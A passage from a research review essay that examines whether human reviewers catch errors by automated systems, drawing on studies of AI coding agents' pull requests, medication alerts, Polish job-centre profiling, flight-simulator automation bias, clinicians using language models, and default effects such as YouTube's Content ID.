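| GitHub projects in the 2025 comparison | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| dotnet/runtime | 67.9% | 87.1% (Microsoft staff), 79.7% (others) |
| Five projects, mostly Devin | 41% | 80% |

Rejecting an agent's pull request often doesn't mean the code was wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. Toub closed one pull request on dotnet/runtime even though Copilot had implemented the request correctly, because the implementation revealed that the existing behaviour was intentional.

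In another case, Devin proposed deleting two lines from the software project crewAI to fix a performance problem. Someone posted an AI-written review, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

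Much of the apparent strictness towards Devin comes from human authors being able to merge their own work without anyone's approval. In the five projects, someone other than the author approved 35% of agent pull requests and 53% of human ones. People merged almost all of these approved pull requests, 95% of the agent ones and 96% of the human ones. But they also merged 61% of the human pull requests that nobody else had approved, compared with 12% of the unapproved agent ones. Merges without approval account for a little over half of the gap between the overall merge rates, which were 41% for agent pull requests and 80% for human ones.

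### How much human review merged code gets

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Their counts also allow a comparison limited to projects that had both agent and human pull requests:

| | Agent, all projects | Agent, projects with both | Human, projects with both |
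|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review involving a person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about the same share of agent changes as human changes, so the 61.4% figure seems to depend largely on which projects use agents. But the kind of involvement often differed. About 26% of people's comments on agent changes in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human changes. These records would also miss any developer who read a change carefully without commenting.

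*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found a similar pattern by manually inspecting 364 merged agent pull requests, 79.1% of which showed no feedback to the agent or edits by reviewers. People had stepped in on 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests, but on only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. When people do engage with AI-written code, they may have more to discuss. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

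Review may have become more common since these pull requests appeared. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly the same level as human pull requests, 14%, by early 2026. Duma and colleagues found that about 69% of human pull requests had no human review, so the two studies must differ greatly in their projects or in what they count as a review.

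It also matters who reviews the code. In the data from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of its pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests were examined only by the person who wrote them. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of review, since someone who asked for a change and wants it finished isn't independent.

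### Do reviewers get used to agents?

Attention among Anthropic's testers dropped within one session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar drop over several months in 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. These reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

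Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval best explains these results. Approval rose more closely with each reviewer's experience than with the date, pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human changes in the same projects fell over the period. But the rise in approval, like the 97% figure, doesn't show whether the approved changes were good. The agents received updates during 2025, and reviewers who learn what an agent does well may reasonably comment less. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish justified trust from carelessness. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern, but it draws on the same collection of pull requests, so it adds little independent support.

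This can be consistent with the increase in review that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found. People could be reviewing more changes but looking at each one less closely.

### Why reverts undercount mistakes

Developers rarely revert merged code, whether an agent or a person wrote it. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, compared how often agent and human commits were reverted in projects that used Claude Code, Aider or OpenHands. Microsoft counted reverted pull requests on dotnet/runtime.

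| Agent | Share of agent changes reverted | Share of other changes reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Copilot on dotnet/runtime | 0.6% (3 of 535) | 0.8% (33 of 4,251) |

Three reverts are too few to establish a difference, as Toub acknowledges. The other 4,251 changes on dotnet/runtime also include automatic updates by bots, and Toub's impression is that most of the team's pull requests now involve substantial help from AI, so the comparison group isn't purely human.

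Reversal rates of around 1% can understate how often changes contain mistakes, because a revert is a clumsy way to correct most of them. If one line in a 200-line change is wrong, a developer will usually just edit that line. Reverting gets harder once other people have built on the change. In both cases, developers correct the mistake without adding to the revert count. Microsoft's method also finds only pull requests with "revert" in the title, and no method can count mistakes that nobody has noticed.

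To find these later corrections, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues took 4,505 merged agent pull requests and searched the next 30 days for bug fixes that touched at least one of the same files. Such a fix followed 22.9% of the pull requests, but many of these fixes had nothing to do with the agent's change. They then checked each pull request and fix with a model they had compared with human judges, and found a fix for the agent's own change in 4.5% of cases, several times the revert rates above.

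For the period in which agents and people could be compared, the figures were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds that a merged change needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed agent code, and people opened 27.4%.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. After adjustment for project and file type, the rate of corrections was 49% higher for agent code. The difference in reverts was not statistically significant, so counting only reverts would have missed the problem. Projects that merged more code without review also tended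 to rewrite agent code sooner, relative to human code. This may be because review catches mistakes, but projects that review less may also differ in many other ways.

### How firm is the comparison with human code?

Khosravani and Mockus reached a more favourable conclusion about agents. For each bug fixed by a person, they checked who had made the previous change to the same file. AI agents had made that change less often than their share of all commits would predict, which Khosravani and Mockus take as evidence that agents don't introduce more defects. But their measure counts only fixes by people. If agents correct most of their own mistakes, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, it leaves out most fixes to agents' mistakes.

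*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is the most useful attempt to settle the disagreement. It tested whether developers changed agent code sooner than human code, using 854,139 lines from 215 projects and 88 combinations of reasonable methods. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the analyses almost never found that they did. For Devin, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner when each line counted as separate evidence, but only 3 did when the analysis allowed for lines from the same project being related.

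The allowance is clearly right, because deleting a 1,000-line file is one decision about the agent's work, not 1,000. Xia and Miller made a similar allowance, so their result doesn't fail for this reason. But Rahman and colleagues found that the conclusion about extra corrections depends on how researchers identify bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, while language models agreed with the judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other. Xia and Miller relied mainly on rules and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels closely matched a person's in a check of 100 commits, but that is a small sample for such an important step.

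The evidence that agent code needs more correction is therefore suggestive but thin. Several of the studies share one dataset, and much of the code comes from 2025 agents, which are much less capable than current ones. All of the code comes from public projects, where outsiders can see both the reviews and the mistakes. Nobody in these studies planted known mistakes in pull requests, so there is no equivalent of the 13.6% for finished code. A team can't tell from its merge rate or revert rate whether its reviewers catch an agent's mistakes.

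## Do professionals overrule a machine when it is wrong?

To learn whether reviewers catch mistakes, someone has to find out which of the machine's outputs were wrong, then compare how the reviewers treated those with how they treated the rest. There are four possible results:

| | Person follows the machine | Person overrules the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Correct decision | Person introduces an error |
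| Machine is wrong | Error stands | Person catches the error |

Good reviewers overrule selectively, rejecting most of the wrong outputs and few of the right ones. If a person sees every output, the overturn rate is the share in the right-hand column, which includes both the errors people catch and the errors they introduce.

Medication alerts show how misleading that sum can be. When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy or an unsafe dose. Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of these warnings, according to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) also checked whether a sample of dismissals was appropriate.

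| Type of warning | Warnings dismissed | Dismissals judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has an allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Drug or dose may not suit the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| All types | 53% | 53% |

Doctors dismissed the allergy and kidney warnings about equally often, but multiplying the columns shows that they wrongly dismissed about 6% of the allergy warnings and 69% of the kidney warnings. A hospital with these figures should send fewer allergy warnings and get its doctors to take the kidney warnings seriously. From the dismissal rates alone, it would have no reason to treat the two differently.

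### Why Polish counsellors hardly ever changed a profile

Staff in Poland's job centres accepted almost everything their software proposed. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles according to their supposed "employment potential". It placed about a third in the lowest profile, which excluded them from most of the help on offer. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports that counsellors could change the computed profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how.

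They don't seem to have accepted the results because they thought them correct. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly.

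Accepting a profile took no effort, but changing one meant typing a justification that the ministry could inspect. The program also displayed a highlighted warning that the system records every change. Staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change, and they had little time to consider making one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in.

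Nobody has published what share of the profiles were wrong. If 5% were, the counsellors' few changes fixed at most 12% of the mistakes. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination.

Some of the changes may not have been corrections. Under the ministry's handbook, counsellors could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. That makes the power to overrule more a safeguard against cheating by the unemployed than against mistakes by the software.

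The 0.58% also leaves out the influence counsellors had before the program calculated anything. They matched each person's spoken answers to options on a fixed list that the person couldn't see. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person who had no registered address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. Someone who picks the answers can get the result they want without overruling the machine, and their influence won't be recorded.

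This hidden discretion means the program had less control over the results than the 0.58% suggests. It doesn't mean unemployed people were better protected, because they couldn't correct an answer they never saw and had no procedure for appealing against the profile. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

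### Child protection calls and bail hearings

Another kind of software helps staff decide which cases need attention first. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program gives a risk score to each phone report of suspected child abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether to investigate. A technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to compare how workers responded to wrong and correct scores.

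The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They were professionals doing their real jobs, so the Polish pattern isn't inevitable. They could probably overrule selectively because they had their own information from hearing the caller.

Judges in the United States have even more freedom to disagree. Many courts give them a risk score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. One widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, adds up points for nine factors. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research, finds that judges overrule such tools at high rates and that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

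A field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, supports the same conclusion. Imai, Jiang and colleagues randomly chose whether the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment in each of 1,891 cases. Seeing it made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The judge may have ignored the score, or the score may have mostly matched what the judge would have decided anyway.

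It is hard to say whether judges are right to overrule so often. The scores are only moderately accurate. When one defendant will go on to miss court or reoffend and another won't, pretrial tools score the first higher 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge may also know things the tool leaves out, such as whether the defendant has shown remorse. But judges can also be swayed by tiredness and by a defendant's manner, which may predict nothing.

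Even with complete court records, nobody could fill in the four-way table. If a judge jails someone whom the tool rated as low risk, that person has no chance to reoffend or to miss court, so nobody can check the prediction. Judges also weigh things other than risk, such as deterrence, so a judge who departs from a score may still agree with the prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little evidence on when overruling improves decisions and when it makes them worse.

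### Following a wrong prompt, or missing what the machine missed

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the right answers. They can also separately measure the two errors of automation bias, which are following a wrong prompt and missing a problem the machine didn't flag.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick provide the classic demonstration in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map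 were always right.

Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction for 6.

| What the aid did | Number of events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
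| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. The "about 6" for students without the aid is their total minus their other scores, since they received no instructions they could wrongly follow.

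Despite these errors, the aid improved the total score by five points. It raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on events it got right and lowered that chance by about 52 points on events it got wrong or missed. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. A designer who looks only at the total score could therefore approve an aid that makes people much worse at catching its mistakes.

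Overestimating the aid's accuracy doesn't explain the result, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds. So a person can know that a machine is unreliable and still leave the monitoring to it.

Trained pilots behaved similarly in a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). A cockpit display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

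Pilots' memories of their own checking aren't reliable either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared. So an organisation can't tell whether review is working by asking reviewers if they looked at the evidence.

### Doctors with bad advice

Experiments with doctors have found the same weakness, to varying degrees. In a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

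| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists were better at recognising when the AI was wrong, though they still gave the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. They weren't simply ignoring the AI, because the three groups did equally well when its suggestions were good.

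Language models can also present a wrong answer with a fluent argument. A randomised trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* gave 44 physicians six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, so the training didn't prevent the errors from affecting them. It may have reduced the effect, but the trial included no untrained physicians for comparison.

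Physicians in the other group received error-free suggestions, and no group worked without ChatGPT. The gap between the scores therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit from good advice. Researchers can't isolate the harm without knowing what each doctor would have decided alone.

### When doctors overrule good advice too

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant they built to search medical literature and answer questions with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after reading CORA's answer and the cited passages. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

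The disagreements are more revealing than the average. In 219 of the 736 answers, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 31 | 17 | 48 |

The physicians kept their own correct answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong, and did not adopt CORA's answer in 36% of the cases where it was right. So they were much more likely to reject bad advice than good.

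But the physicians would have done better by following CORA's advice every time. It was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%, five percentage points more than the physicians achieved with its help. They scored lower because most of the advice they rejected was correct (61 of the 92 cases in the table).

A reviewer can therefore overrule selectively and still not be useful. If all mistakes are equally serious, overruling improves accuracy only when it corrects more errors than it introduces. The more accurate the machine is, the more selective the reviewer has to be to achieve this. Other studies suggest this is a common difficulty. In three randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors working with a language model did not reliably outperform the model alone.

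This result undermines the assumption that adding an expert to a good system must make it more accurate, but it doesn't justify removing doctors from the decision. CORA's questions each had a single correct answer, and the physicians had no patient to examine. In a clinic, a doctor often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't, and some mistakes do far more damage than others.

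CORA's citations were supposed to help physicians tell good answers from bad. When physicians thought none of the cited passages supported a wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage supported it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. They also adopted correct advice more often when it seemed supported, 77% of the time compared with 34%.

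These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it in the source. The pattern still suggests that physicians used the citations to decide whether to trust an answer. This works well unless a source appears to support a wrong answer.

### What 67 changed answers show about pathologists

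In another recent experiment, AI advice did more harm than good by one measure and the reverse by another. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's prediction beside each image. The predictions came from a real program and were accurate for about half of the images but often badly off for the rest.

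The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. If a sample falls below that minimum and nobody notices, the test can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of 25%. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

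By that count, the experts would have been better off without the AI. But their estimates also moved closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results are possible because most improvements don't cross the line. An expert who moves from 40% to 55% when the true figure is 60% has improved the estimate but was already on the correct side.

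The AI may not have caused all of the 38 harmful changes or all of the 29 improvements. Experts often give different estimates when they look at the same image twice, especially near a cut-off. The study had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful changes by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in an earlier review of medical studies. This makes the problem look small because it counts cases in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The same calculation for CORA gives 17 out of 736, or 2.3%, yet physicians gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where CORA could have misled them. The rate across all cases also falls whenever the software makes fewer mistakes, even if people become no better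 at spotting them.

### Distrust, and advice that fits a stereotype

Other research has found people too reluctant to use algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who saw a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They forgave the human's mistakes more readily.

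Studies of how far people revise a number after getting advice point in the other direction. If you estimate 40, hear an adviser say 20 and settle on 30, you have moved halfway. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, but about 45% when the advice came from an algorithm. General practitioners assessing cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI, and the pathologists in Rosbach's own study moved about halfway. The tasks differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so moving halfway isn't in itself a bias.

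Experience of a system's failures may explain part of the conflict. Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, and doctors who dismiss medication alerts have usually seen many pointless ones. In the flight simulator, students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, which fits this explanation. If it is right, people may come to trust a machine too much when it rarely fails and too little when it fails often or visibly.

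People may also choose which advice to follow based on whether it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction about someone from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that gave reason to doubt it. They followed the algorithm no more than the human expert.

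In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible, but the idea that officials follow advice selectively is still more popular than the evidence justifies.

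An overall overturn rate can hide differences in how often officials correct mistakes about different groups. If officials overrule many wrong predictions about people like themselves but few about an unpopular minority, the overall rate could seem acceptable while most of the mistakes about the minority stand. To notice this, an organisation would have to calculate the catch rate separately for each group.

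### Workload, experience, accountability and ease of checking

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on the machine, though the evidence that it leads to more mistakes is mixed. The pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second limit. With the limit, they moved 54% of the way towards the AI's figure, compared with 48% without it. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition. The estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the limit (28 percentage points) than without it (19 points), but 19 cases per condition are too few to support a firm conclusion.

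A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in a busy workplace, which comes from a constant queue of work. Poland's five-minute interviews are closer to that pressure, as are the coding sessions in which Anthropic's testers approved more dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated.

Experience generally helps, but not always. Pathologists with more than 15 years in the field relied on the AI less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was bad, which this measure doesn't show. The mammography study did separate good advice from bad, and its very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. But other research has found that experienced pilots missed more of the problems that automation failed to flag. An expert who has flown for years with a system that almost never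 fails may have stopped checking it.

Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a decision made with AI help is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked it.

Whether accountability helps depends a great deal on what people have to account for. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who personally felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may have been more conscientious people, in which case an employer can't create the effect by announcing a policy.

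Polish counsellors had to justify in writing any change to the computer's profile, but not a decision to accept it, even if it was obviously wrong, so a cautious employee would accept everything. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' mental limitations and neglected conditions like these. The article groups the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, of which only professionalism is mainly about the reviewer.

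A reviewer also needs a way to find out that the machine is wrong. The Allegheny call workers had the caller's account, which didn't depend on the faulty score. An explanation produced by the same system is less useful, because it can be wrong in the same way as the answer. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

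Still, easy access to independent evidence doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The students in the flight simulator had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen as the aid and could check an instruction at a glance, but they followed most of the wrong ones. The difference may be that the call workers had to take in the caller's story to do their job, while the students could get through most of the session without looking at the gauges.

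### How far the experiments carry over

Experiments have shown that professionals sometimes give up correct judgments because a machine's output contradicts them. One analysis of medical studies, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that wrong advice from decision support software raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%. How often this happens in a particular hospital or office is much less certain, and some differences between laboratory and workplace suggest it would happen more often at work, while others suggest less often.

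Participants in most experiments, like Anthropic's testers, have little to lose, so they may accept advice that they would question at work. They also usually have less information than they would about a real patient or claimant. Both differences would make experiments exaggerate how often professionals fail to overrule a machine that is wrong.

On the other hand, machines in experiments fail often. The flight aid failed on 12% of events, and the pathologists' AI was unreliable on about half of the images. A good commercial product might be wrong once in several hundred cases. Its users would see it fail far less often, and a reviewer who had agreed with it for weeks might miss an error that a participant in a short experiment would catch. Participants also know they are being studied, which probably makes them more careful.

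Workplaces add influences that most experiments leave out. A laboratory participant can reject advice with a click and face no consequences. A Polish counsellor had to explain the decision to a ministry, and a doctor who takes every medication alert seriously may fall behind with patients. An American judge has the authority to ignore a score and often does. These circumstances differ so much that a catch rate from one profession is a poor guide to the rate in another, even when the software is equally accurate.

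The Allegheny study is valuable because the researchers observed real decisions and could also tell which scores were wrong. This was possible only because a fault had occurred and they could reconstruct the correct scores afterwards. Most organisations have no such record of their software's mistakes.

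## What happens when nobody acts: defaults and deadlines

The radiologists and pathologists in these experiments looked at the machine's suggestion, but many provisional actions become final without anyone looking at them, because silence counts as agreement under the rules.

Unlike automation bias, the default effect doesn't require anyone to trust the machine. Suppose YouTube's software wrongly claims two pianists' own recordings for a record company. One pianist assumes the software must have found something and accepts the claim, which is automation bias. The other knows the claim is wrong but never gets round to disputing it, which is the default effect. Neither pianist files a dispute, so YouTube's data looks the same for both.

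Telling the two pianists how often the software errs might persuade the first to object, but the second already knew. A rule that cancelled the claim unless the record company confirmed it would help both. An experiment can isolate the effect of the default by keeping the machine's output the same and changing only what happens if the person does nothing.

### How much the default matters

In experiments reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that people stuck with the existing arrangement disproportionately often. In one experiment, described in *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006), participants imagined they had inherited money and chose among four investments. They were more likely to pick an investment if the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial bias toward the status quo in faculty members' real choices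 of health plans and retirement programmes.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American employer that began enrolling new staff in its retirement savings plan automatically, while leaving them free to opt out. The change more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Inertia also led many to keep the contribution rate and investment fund the employer had picked, and in many cases they missed part of the employer's matching payments as a result.

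*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. The opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points. For example, if 40% of people would opt in to something, about 67% would keep it if they had to opt out.

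The 58 results varied a great deal. Of these, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Chance differences between samples could explain only about 2% of the variation. An organisation that changes a default can therefore expect some effect, but the average is a poor guide to how large it will be.

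Researchers also disagree about whether the average is too high. Journals may prefer studies that find an effect, which would inflate any average of published work. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found, if anything, the opposite. One method suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. But the team warns that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much.

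A broader dispute began in 2022, when Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 effects of "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave all the options open. The average was 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. They considered the evidence for that category inconclusive.

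That correction depends on the assumption that researchers obtained many negative results and left them unpublished. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects were positive, whereas a symmetrical spread around zero implies that nearly half of the true effects are negative. The data fit equally well if most nudges do little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. Even under the correction by Maier and colleagues, the true effects in the expected direction average 0.26.

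Neither reanalysis separates defaults from other interventions, so neither refutes the 2019 estimate, but together they give good reason to suspect that 27 points is too high. The pension result doesn't depend on this dispute because it comes from a large change in what real employees did with their own pay.

Time may also matter. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults helped when people had to decide quickly and made little or no difference when they had longer. A hurried caseworker is probably more susceptible to the default effect than one with more time. But a 30-day deadline won't necessarily protect people from it, because someone who never opens the letter spends no time on the decision.

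Few studies have directly tested what people do when an AI's choice is already filled in. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 employed adults in South Korea first chose a pension portfolio, then saw one that an AI system recommended and could revise their choice. Anyone who did nothing kept their own portfolio, so the experiment measures the effect of the advice but not the effect of making the AI's choice the default. Starting half of the participants on the AI's portfolio would show how much the default adds.

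Handing the decision to another machine may not avoid the problem. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) tested AI agents on a game, earlier run with people, in which players choose between baskets of prizes. In some rounds the agents could accept a preselected basket. As the title indicates, the agents overreacted to nudges. Those models are now old, but anyone who uses an AI agent as a reviewer should check whether its answers change with the default.

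### Why people leave things as they are

The simplest explanation is that disputing a decision takes time and effort, while accepting it takes none. Designers can also make opting out harder, as Chile did when it replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

People may also read the default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea thought that employees kept the standard contribution partly because they took it for investment advice. People who receive an official refusal may likewise assume that somebody has weighed their case, even if software produced the refusal in a second. Here the default effect overlaps with automation bias, because the person does trust the decision.

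A third explanation is that people are attached to the current state. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist who bought Bordeaux years ago. A bottle that cost $10 would now sell for $200, but the economist will neither sell nor buy at that price. The usual account is that losing something feels worse than gaining it feels good. *Inertia and loss aversion* compares this account with plain inertia, which could produce much of the same behaviour.

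Finally, people may fear more blame for harm they cause by acting than for harm they allow by doing nothing. The Polish job counsellors had good reason to fear this, since they had to justify every profile they changed but not the ones they accepted.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the first three explanations by having two people rate how far each study's design involved effort, endorsement or attachment. Defaults worked better when they looked like an endorsement or like the current state of affairs. Effort made no measurable difference. This is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out, and the raters had to guess what participants were thinking. In systems where people contest decisions, the effort often ranges from one click to months of correspondence.

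### How silence decides copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID treats a failure to respond as a decision at almost every step. Record companies, film studios and other rightsholders supply reference files of their works. The software compares uploaded videos with these files and automatically claims any that match. A claim can block the video, but in 2025 rightsholders chose to earn money from more than 90% of their claims, usually through advertising shown with the video.

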